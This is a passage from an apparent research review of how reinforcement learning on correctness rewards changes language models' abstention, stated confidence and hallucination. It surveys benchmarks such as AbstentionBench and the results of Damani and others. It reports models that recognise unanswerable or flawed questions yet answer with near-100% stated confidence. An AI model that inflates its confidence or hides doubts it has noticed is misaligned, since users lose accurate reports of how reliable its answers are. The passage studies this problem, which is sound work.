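The learned caution also depended on the prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, only half of which invited it to say "I don't know", then tested it without the invitation. Its score on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Perhaps the model almost never refused without the invitation during training, so there were almost no such refusals to reward.

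Their starting models also show that reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce refusals to near zero. MiMo-7B-RL had already been through reinforcement learning at Xiaomi, yet it refused 71% of the unanswerable SelfAware questions before this further training. Song and colleagues found near-zero rates using one training recipe on models that seldom refused to begin with.

### AbstentionBench and the role of RLVR

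*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing context, false premises, unknown answers or outdated facts. It also defines abstention more broadly, so a model can abstain by expressing doubt, asking for clarification or pointing out the problem. A language model judges the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

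The best-known result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from the two models in the last two rows of the table. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

| Models compared | Training added | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B, before and after | RLVR | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
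| Tülu 3 70B, before and after | RLVR | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 Distill | SFT on reasoning | 0.66 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and s1.1 | SFT on reasoning | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.80 |

Both of those models learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from other reasoning models, not through reinforcement learning. Their large drops therefore show what can happen when a model copies that style, which may itself come from RLVR. The Tülu 3 models isolate the RLVR stage, where recall fell by only 1 or 2 points. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that RLVR degrades abstention, but changes this small are weak evidence. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 0.66, close to the 0.69 of GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length.

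*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary instruction-following versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered, even when the prompt warned that information might be missing. Some of these pairs differ in more than one stage of training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either.

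The models often notice the problem and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed doubts in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. The models that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined first mentioned missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* also concludes that reasoning models internally recognize unsolvable problems but fail to say so. This fits the explanation from the reward, since training on answerable problems discourages a model from acting on a gap but not from spotting one.

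Changing the training data can partly restore abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models with GRPO on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. A plain binary reward, which counted abstention as correct on those questions, improved abstention but lowered accuracy on answerable ones by about 2 points. A binary reward is therefore compatible with abstaining, as long as "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer.

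### Newer models

Models released since then still answer many questions that they shouldn't. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 99 flawed research-level maths problems that mathematicians had submitted in good faith. A model got credit only for identifying the flaw. GLM-5 scored 49%, GPT-5 43%, Gemini 3 Pro 41%, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B 3%. Larger models and longer reasoning brought steady gains on the solvable problems but not on the flawed ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found a similar imbalance in 17 models working as agents, which on average succeeded in 81% of tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should hold back. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did at least as well at holding back as at acting.

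These benchmarks measure finished models, so they can't show which stage of training is responsible, but they do show how much abstention varies between models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers (2026)* tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most.

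Most of the variation between these models therefore reflects how readily they abstain in general, largely regardless of whether a correct answer is available. Part of the reason may be that the subject is difficult, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice when it is missing.

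## Overconfidence on factual questions after training on other tasks

Training on maths can make a model stop refusing factual questions that have no answer. In the experiments that measured stated confidence on factual questions, models trained on maths or reading comprehension became a few points more confident on other subjects, while their accuracy there changed little. But most of their overconfidence on those subjects existed before this training, and part of the increase may come from how the researchers asked the models for their confidence.

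### Trained on reading comprehension, tested on recall

Damani and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two different paragraphs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, and took 32 attempts per question. They rewarded only correct formatting and exact matches with the reference answer. They gave the model eight paragraphs with every training question, but left out one of the two necessary paragraphs in a third of the questions and both in another third. On those questions, the model could still earn the reward for a correct answer by guessing or remembering it.

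They then tested the model on six datasets it had not been trained on. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test factual recall without giving the model any text to consult. The others cover graduate-level science (GPQA), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and maths (MATH-500 and GSM8K). The table gives results in percent, before and after training. The last column is accuracy plus ECE.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Ceiling on mean confidence |
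| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (the trained task) | 39.7 → 63.0 | 53 → 37 | 93 → 100 |
| SimpleQA | 13.5 → 12.4 | 81 → 88 | 95 → 100 |
| TriviaQA | 57.8 → 62.2 | 37 → 38 | 95 → 100 |
| GPQA | 39.5 → 39.5 | 51 → 60 | 91 → 100 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6 → 90.8 | 0 → 9 | 89 → 100 |
| MATH-500 | 46.8 → 38.6 | 49 → 61 | 96 → 100 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 → 80.1 | 22 → 20 | 96 → 100 |
| Average of the six other datasets | 53.3 → 53.9 | 40 → 46 | 93 → 100 |

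Confidence rose by about 7 points both on HotpotQA and on the other six datasets. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, so ECE fell by 16 points, which obscured the rise in confidence. On the others, accuracy rose by less than 1 point on average, so nearly all of the added confidence was overconfidence. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose almost as much as confidence, so its result falls in between.

After training, the Brier score matched the error rate on every dataset and AUROC was 0.50, so the model stated practically 100% confidence every time, and its confidence was no help in telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It had been little help before training, when AUROC averaged only 0.54 across the six datasets and was already about 0.50 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

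One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The starting model named Lisa Levin with 95% confidence, and the trained model named Laurence C. Smith with 100%. Both were badly overconfident, the trained one only slightly more so.

### Was it the training or the prompt?

The trained model had never stated a confidence number in training, so the researchers added a sentence beginning "My verbalized confidence in my answer" to its finished response and let the model complete it with a number. They instead prompted the starting model to think about its confidence and include a number in its response, and added the sentence only if it didn't give one. The two models therefore differ in prompt as well as training.

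Damani and colleagues also tested the trained model with a longer prompt that told it to list its uncertainties before stating its confidence. Its ECE on the six datasets was 39%, about the same as the starting model's 40% without the longer prompt. They don't report the starting model's result with the longer prompt. Training may have made the model state 100% by default while leaving it able to give lower numbers.

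### Maths training and other models

Damani and colleagues trained the same base model separately on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from Big-Math, a large collection of maths questions. Average accuracy on three maths tests rose from 56.1% to 72.9%, and ECE fell from 39% to 26%. On factual recall, ECE went the other way:

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 13.5% → 15.2% | 81% → 84% | 0.50 → 0.53 |
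| TriviaQA | 57.8% → 58.3% | 37% → 43% | 0.51 → 0.50 |

These figures can't show exactly how confident the maths-trained model became. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 101% on TriviaQA and 105% on HotpotQA. A sum clearly above 100% means the model was underconfident on some answers, so its ECE doesn't measure only overconfidence.

In a separate experiment, Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths. Its ECE on maths improved, and they also tested it on eight other datasets, at least half of which measure factual recall. The next table compares their result with those of Damani and colleagues, who repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two more models. All values are averages in percent over datasets outside the training task.

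| Model and training task | Accuracy | Ceiling on mean confidence | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 53.3 → 53.9 | 93.3 → 99.9 | 40 → 46 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | 47.8 → 50.8 | 95.8 → 98.8 | 48 → 48 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.8 → 65.5 | 90.8 → 94.5 | 28 → 29 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 45.4 → 43.9 | 92.3 → 95.4 | 47 → 52 |

The ceiling on confidence rose by 3 to 7 points in every row, but whether ECE also rose depended on accuracy. OLMo-2 gained 3 points of accuracy, enough to cancel the effect of its higher ceiling on ECE. The maths-trained Qwen3-8B lost 1.5 points of accuracy while its ceiling rose by 3.1 points, and these two changes account for the whole increase in its ECE.

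In all four cases, the gap before training was much larger than any increase from training. Training also didn't always make the stated numbers much less informative. For the maths-trained Qwen3-8B, AUROC on the eight datasets fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

### What studies of hallucination measure

Most studies of hallucination in reasoning models count false answers but don't measure confidence. A model can give more false answers because it recalls fewer facts, or because it answers where it used to abstain. But lower accuracy increases overconfidence unless confidence falls too.

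*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares released reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. It concludes that SFT followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. The table gives the accuracy of each pair in percent, with the non-reasoning model first.

| Reasoning model | Reasoning training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
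| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RL | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT, then RL | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | SFT, then RL | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |

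The losses after reinforcement learning alone are large, but the benefit of doing SFT first is less certain. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with a base model. The two Qwen3-32B figures come from one model with its reasoning mode off and on, so the difference between them reflects the effect of reasoning before answering, not of training. The developers also used different data and methods, and Yao and colleagues call for experiments that control for these differences.

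Some of the lost accuracy comes from repetition rather than confident false claims. In 15% to 18% of its wrong answers, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same flawed thought. In one example, it repeated an invented line of dialogue from a television series until it ran out of room, and never gave an answer.

Yao and colleagues measured confidence for some of these models on TriviaQA as the share of ten responses that agreed with the most common answer. DeepMath-Zero's calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.114 to 0.156, probably because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. If the accuracies in the table also hold for the most common answers, its highest possible mean confidence fell from 66% to 50%. On the same assumption, GLM-4-Z1-32B's highest possible mean confidence stayed at 83% while its ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120, so the improvement in ECE matches the gain in accuracy.

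They also trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether it would answer correctly. They concluded that the models with only one stage of training had partly lost this information. That evidence is doubtful because nine of the ten classifier scores are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies.

Li and Ng (2025) were more pessimistic in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They compared six pairs of models on three tests of truthfulness and found more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. Only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had been through such reinforcement learning. The other four had learned from R1's outputs through supervised fine-tuning.

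The two studies disagree most clearly about R1. It beat DeepSeek-V3 on both recall tests used by Yao and colleagues, but Li and Ng found it less truthful than V3 on all three of their tests. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, R1 scored 45.2% and V3 scored 53.0%. On HaluEval-QA, where the model picks the correct answer from two options, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%. A model can get better at recalling obscure facts while getting worse at rejecting plausible falsehoods, because these are different skills.

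Other results from Li and Ng are hard to attribute to false beliefs. A seven-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where random guessing would score 50%, which suggests that many of its responses didn't give a usable choice. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so reasoning models don't always hallucinate more.

None of these studies isolates the effect of training on code. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) includes code, but its results cover mathematical and code reasoning, not factual recall. The hallucination comparisons include no models released after 2025, and models have since become much stronger. Error rates from the 2026 system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, would extend these comparisons to newer models but couldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

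### When the training questions are factual

Correctness rewards can improve factual recall, even though the RL-only models lost accuracy. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on factual questions with a binary reward and no written reasoning. They removed test questions that asked about a fact in the training set. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama-3.1, from 23% to 37% for OLMo-2 and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5. Accuracy also rose on TriviaQA and PopQA, but changed by less than a percentage point on SimpleQA.

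Training mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. After training, one or two samples were as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 samples had been before. With 256 samples, the models did nearly as well before training as after. Of the questions a model got wrong before training, it got about half right afterward if the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, but only 6% to 13% if the correct answer had appeared in none of them.

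This is sharpening, and in this case it improved accuracy. But the best of the three models still got more than half of the Natural Questions test wrong, and Yang and colleagues' main results don't show whether training also made the models more confident in those wrong answers.

When a model reasons in writing, training it on factual questions also reinforces false statements in the reasoning behind a correct answer, as Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) point out in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. For example, a model might claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona, withdraw the claim, and still answer the question correctly, and training would then reinforce the false claim along with the answer.

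To measure this, they trained six models with GRPO on questions from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. They turned false statements from rewarded responses into multiple-choice questions. After the update, the models chose the false statement 4.8 percentage points more often on average. The models learned the statements they had withdrawn almost exactly as well as the others. When "none of the above" was available and correct, the models chose it 7.2 points less often than before.

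On questions the models had not trained on, the increase was only 0.2 points, and "none of the above" showed no consistent change. Memorized falsehoods can therefore make a model overconfident about the facts it trained on, but they can't explain why training on maths would raise its confidence in trivia.

### Why confidence might carry over

The simplest explanation is that the model learns to state high confidence whatever the question. After HotpotQA training, the model stated almost 100% confidence both on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time, and on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 91% of the time. Better calibration can also carry over to other tasks. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model trained only on maths, with a reward that also scored its confidence, became better calibrated on SimpleQA, although its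 accuracy there was very low.

A correctness reward doesn't act on the stated confidence, so training must change it indirectly. Training may remove expressions of doubt from the reasoning, which then leads the model to state a high number. Damani and colleagues give an example in which the text needed to find the actor Jacques Sernas's nationality is missing. The starting model noted that it had no direct information, guessed Italian and stated 80% confidence. The trained model said he was American without expressing any doubt. Sernas was a Lithuanian-born Frenchman. The longer prompt, which asked for doubts, lowered the trained model's ECE on other datasets from 46% to 39%, which fits this explanation. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly, for example by editing the doubts out of the starting model's reasoning and asking for its confidence again.

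Written reasoning may contribute in another way. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools, once with a reasoning step before each action and once without. Tool hallucination, which includes calling a tool when none is available, rose moderately without the reasoning step and far more with it. According to Ravikumar's summary, training on school maths problems also raised tool hallucination, although the training data contained no tools. The proposed cause is that training disrupts the model's internal representations of whether a tool is reliable but leaves its general reasoning intact. Calling a tool that doesn't exist is overconfident behaviour, so the maths result is evidence that training on maths can increase such behaviour on an unrelated task, but it doesn't show that the same disruption affects factual recall.

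Large changes to the model's parameters are a less likely cause. Yao and colleagues found that, relative to their base models, GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters had changed nearly 300 times as much on average as DeepMath-Zero's. Yet GLM-4-Z1-32B became slightly better at TriviaQA, while DeepMath-Zero's score fell by 20 points.

Part of Li and Ng's theoretical explanation for hallucination conflicts with what happens in training. They argue that when correct answers are rare, a model must keep its outputs varied to find them, which produces more false statements. In many RLVR runs, however, entropy falls quickly. They also note that training does not correct a model that always gives the same wrong answer. This can explain why confident errors survive training, but not why confidence rises on questions that were not part of the training.

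## Token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour compared

A model can look cautious by one measure of confidence and overconfident by another. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model in situations that called for uncertainty wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to give a number. That experiment didn't examine RLVR, but measures of confidence also differ in models trained with a binary correctness reward. After such training, the probability of the final answer token and the stated confidence can be equally inflated, yet only the token probability may help to find errors.

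### Why the answer token is nearly certain

Yaldiz and colleagues found that the final answer token had a probability near 1 before and after GRPO. To explain this, they ran two tests on the three Qwen3 models before reinforcement learning. In the first, they sampled 64 solutions per question and recorded the probability of each answer token.

In the second test, they took an answer that the model had given with near certainty, say B, and replaced the reasoning before it with reasoning from a different question in the same dataset that led to a different answer, say D. They then let the model answer again.

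| Result | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samples with an answer token above 0.99, CommonsenseQA | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Samples with an answer token above 0.99, OpenAI Moderation | 99.8% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Answers that switched with the reasoning, CommonsenseQA | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Answers that switched with the reasoning, OpenAI Moderation | 100.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

Wrong answers also had probabilities close to 1. The 1.7B model got 67.5% of the CommonsenseQA test questions right. If it did about as well on the sampled questions, at least 30% of its answers there were wrong and had a probability above 0.99.

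When the answers switched, the new answer token also had a probability close to 1, even though the reasoning before it addressed a different question. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the token extracts a decision already made in the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not whether the reasoning is sound. They replaced the reasoning but never removed it or added doubts to it, so the test doesn't show whether hesitant reasoning would lower the token's probability.

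The probability of an answer a to a question q is a sum over all the reasoning r that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

The last factor, the answer token's probability, is nearly always close to 0 or 1. The model's uncertainty is in the other factor, the choice of reasoning. In the divisor example, for example, the eight solutions reach different answers.

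Yaldiz and colleagues argue that RLVR can't fix this because the model produces almost no calibrated samples to reinforce. That can't be the whole explanation, because a binary correctness reward ignores the token's probability and so wouldn't favour calibrated samples even if there were plenty. The shortage would matter more if the reward scored that probability.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues that nothing in the correctness reward lowers the probability of a confident error. GRPO does give the answer token of a wrong solution a negative advantage, but this has little effect when the token is nearly certain. The update changes a sampled token's score in proportion to A(1 − π), where A is the token's advantage and π is its probability. Since 1 − π is 0.5 for a token at 50% and 0.01 for a token at 99%, the same penalty has a fiftieth of the effect on the second token. This would help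 explain why the confidence histograms looked almost the same before and after GRPO.

### Equal overconfidence, unequal value

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on HotpotQA. On the same answers, they compared the model's stated confidence with its answer probability, the average probability of the tokens in the final answer.

Answer probability was almost as overconfident as stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36 against 0.37, but its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence. Accuracy was 63%, so the mean answer probability was at most 99%. Most of the useful information was therefore probably in small differences near the top of the scale.

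This pattern can occur with just ten answers, six of them right. One signal gives all ten a confidence of 97%. The other gives 99% to five answers, four of them right, and 95% to the other five, two of them right.

| Signal | ECE | Brier | AUROC | ECE after rescaling | Brier after rescaling | AUROC after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 97% | 0.37 | 0.377 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
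| Five at 99%, five at 95% | 0.37 | 0.369 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

Rescaling uses questions with known answers to find a better number for each level of confidence. Here it changes 99% to 80% and 95% to 40%, the actual accuracies of the two groups. The constant signal has only one level, which rescaling changes to 60%, the overall accuracy. Both signals are then perfectly calibrated on average, but only the one with two levels separates better answers from worse ones. Someone with time to check five answers would catch three of the four errors by checking the group originally at 95%. With the constant signal, they would have to choose at random and would catch two on average.

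A low ECE after rescaling is weak evidence that a signal is useful. Yaldiz and colleagues rescaled the answer-token probabilities of their GRPO models with two standard methods. ECE fell in 11 of 12 cases, for example from 10.7 to 4.1 points for the 8B model on the moderation data, but they didn't report AUROC. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) rescaled the stated confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The model's ECE fell from 0.241 to 0.018, although its AUROC was only 0.53.

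Answer probability isn't always informative after RLVR either. The table gives its AUROC for both of the Qwen2.5-7B models that Damani and colleagues trained.

| Test | Trained on HotpotQA | Trained on maths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GPQA | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA | 0.42 | 0.45 |

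On SimpleQA, wrong answers tended to have slightly higher probabilities than right ones. On HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary paragraphs missing, the HotpotQA model's score dropped from 0.72 to 0.61.

Both models started from the same base model, but answer probability was a good guide to maths errors only for the model trained on HotpotQA, not the one trained on maths. Maths training may have destroyed a useful signal, but the two runs also differed in learning rate and maximum response length. Damani and colleagues don't report answer probability for the base model, so it is unclear whether HotpotQA training created, preserved or weakened the signal behind the 0.72.

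The maths-trained model's solutions still contained evidence of its errors. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7B model to read them and predict whether each answer was right. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.78 on the maths tests, compared with 0.52 for answer probability and 0.47 for stated confidence.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tested whether a model's internal state still reveals mistakes as RLVR training proceeds. The researchers took 13 checkpoints from the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B, planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal state. For the main type of mistake, AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training. A classifier for distinguishing early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer token but near chance in the reasoning steps. RLVR therefore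 seems to have changed the output without damaging the internal signal of a mistake. The study covers only one small model on school arithmetic, and detecting planted mistakes isn't the same as predicting the model's own errors.

Stated confidence may fail to use such signals because a separate process produces it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small set of model components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important ones greatly improved calibration. The models were instruction-tuned, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR.

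### Agreement across samples

A fourth estimate, which Nakkiran and colleagues used, is the share of repeated attempts that give the most common answer. For the divisor question, three of eight solutions end in 24, so the estimate is 37.5%. Because it doesn't rely on a single piece of reasoning, this method estimates the sum in the formula above, including the uncertainty about which reasoning the model will write. However, it requires the model to answer many times.

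Agreement between a model's answers often works well as a confidence estimate in studies that did not specifically choose RLVR-trained models. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) compares agreement, token probability and stated confidence in three models that take images as well as text. Agreement matched correctness best in two of the models and token probability did in the third, while stated confidence did worse than both.

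Two estimates used by Wang, Luo and colleagues, "self-consistency" and "token probability", are versions of stated confidence despite their names. The first uses repeated samples to choose an answer, then averages the confidence stated in the samples that gave that answer. The second is the average of the possible stated values, weighted by the probability of each digit.

Sharpening makes agreement a less reliable sign of correctness because the model repeats its errors more often. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 60% of attempts before training and 95% afterwards, agreement rises but the answer is still wrong. The samples all come from the same parameters, so 32 matching answers are not 32 independent pieces of evidence. They show that the model reliably produces the answer, which is evidence of correctness only if the model tends to be right when it is consistent.

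In the models that Kim and colleagues tested, answer entropy fell even on questions that the original model had almost never solved. As attempts converge on the same answer, the agreement between them approaches the near-certain probability of the answer token and loses its advantage over that probability.

When a model's repeated attempts at a question still produce different answers, they can show that its stated confidence is too high. If a model answers 24, 18 and 20 in three attempts and states 100% each time, its confidences add up to 300%, although at most one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues calculated these totals by averaging the stated confidence for each distinct answer and adding the averages. On datasets other than HotpotQA, the RLVR model's totals exceeded 100%.

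### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence predicts behaviour. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models first had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the token probability of each chosen answer and rescaled it using another 1,000 questions. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to rate their confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

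The same questions were then repeated with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question. A rise of 10 percentage points in its token-probability confidence was associated with a fall of about 12 points in its chance of abstaining.

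The next table shows how well each reading predicted abstention. Pseudo-R² measures how much the predictors improve a statistical model's fit, with 0 meaning no improvement. Every version of that model also controls for the question's difficulty, its meaning and how easily a search could find relevant text.

| Model | AUROC for correctness: token / stated | Pseudo-R²: controls only | With token probability | With stated confidence | With both |
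| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

In all four models, token probability and stated confidence each improved the prediction of abstention when added to the other. The correlation between the two was only 0.32 to 0.43. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at identifying correct answers but predicted abstention about as well. The gains from combining them were modest, and the two together still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

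The researchers tested whether confidence affects abstention by changing Gemma's internal activity while it answered. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed this activity in a "low confidence" direction, and on 7.0% when they pushed it the opposite way. But they had found the direction by comparing cases where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with cases where the gap was small. The direction may therefore include a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, so the large effect is weaker evidence of causation than it appears.

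Behaviour also depends on the confidence level above which a model is more likely to answer than abstain. The estimated threshold was 77% for GPT-4o and 39% for Gemma, so at 60% confidence GPT-4o would usually abstain and Gemma would usually answer.

RLVR could therefore reduce abstention either by raising the model's confidence or by lowering the confidence it requires before answering. A binary correctness reward favours a threshold of zero, so the near-zero refusal rates that Song and colleagues found after training could occur without any rise in the model's confidence. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that stronger RLVR models attempt far more factual questions, which could also happen without a rise in confidence.

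Kumaran and colleagues can't distinguish between these possibilities because they didn't vary reinforcement learning. They also tested models that answered without written reasoning. Measuring confidence and abstention at successive checkpoints of an RLVR run would help separate the two causes.

### The readings side by side

The table includes results from earlier sections and treats agreement across samples as a separate reading.

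| Reading | What it measures | Effect of RLVR | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer token after reasoning | How clearly the reasoning points to the answer | Stays near 100%; its value for finding errors varies by task | Good for models that start near 100%, but mostly from one model family; no test on a calibrated starting model |
| Agreement across samples | How consistently separate attempts reach the same answer | Rises, including on questions the model gets wrong | Strong for the rise, which appears in several models; limited for the effect on calibration |
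| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked | Usually rises by a few points towards 100%; sometimes stops distinguishing right from wrong answers | Moderate: several training runs agree, but the starting models were already overconfident and some prompts differed |
| Behaviour | Whether the model answers or abstains, which depends on its confidence and the level it requires | Abstention falls, sometimes to near zero, if training never rewards it | Mixed: large drops in four small models, but only 1 or 2 points in the Tülu 3 models |

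## Why reasoning models can be better calibrated than chat models

Training for correct answers tends to push stated confidence towards 100%, yet released reasoning models often state their confidence more accurately than chat models of the same size. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Most of the advantage seems to come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The reasoning model they examined most closely had learned by SFT, not reinforcement learning.

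### The comparison

All the models had about 32 billion parameters, and each answered 1,000 questions per dataset. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall. The other four datasets are maths and non-maths subsets of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions.

The researchers prompted every model to reason step by step to an answer, assess its confidence by reviewing its thinking, and choose one of ten classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Three of the reasoning models rarely reviewed their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence into their reasoning that made them do it. Giving the chat models a separate turn for this review didn't make them as well calibrated as the reasoning models.

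On TriviaQA, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129, compared with 0.042 for the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although their accuracy was almost equal (71.8% and 72.7%). The chat model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence classes. R1-Distill used a wider range of classes, but rarely went below "Better than even" (0.5–0.6). Over five resampled sets of questions, the average ECEs were 0.100 and 0.051, so R1-Distill was still better calibrated, but by a smaller margin.

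The count of 33 slightly overstates the reasoning models' advantage because it leaves out ECE on the four multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU-Pro maths, where R1-Distill's ECE was worse than the chat model's (0.105 against 0.094). The preprint also reports identical results for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so at least six of the 36 comparisons are unreliable.

The advantage also depends on how the model expresses its confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a number instead of a class, R1-Distill's ECE on TriviaQA rose to 0.184, only slightly better than the chat model's 0.195. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill was slightly worse, at 0.380 against 0.374. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the chat model's did, with an AUROC of 0.806 against 0.735 on TriviaQA. Damani and colleagues and Wang, Luo and colleagues also asked for numbers in their training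 experiments, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### How reasoning changes stated confidence

Yoon and colleagues ran three tests of whether the reasoning itself improves calibration. In the first, they cut off each model's reasoning at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and asked the model for its answer and confidence at each point. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on, while the chat models' calibration showed no consistent trend and sometimes got worse.

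For the second test, they removed parts of R1-Distill's reasoning and asked again. GPT-4.1 edited the text for the third and fourth rows of the table.

| R1-Distill's reasoning | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the review of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
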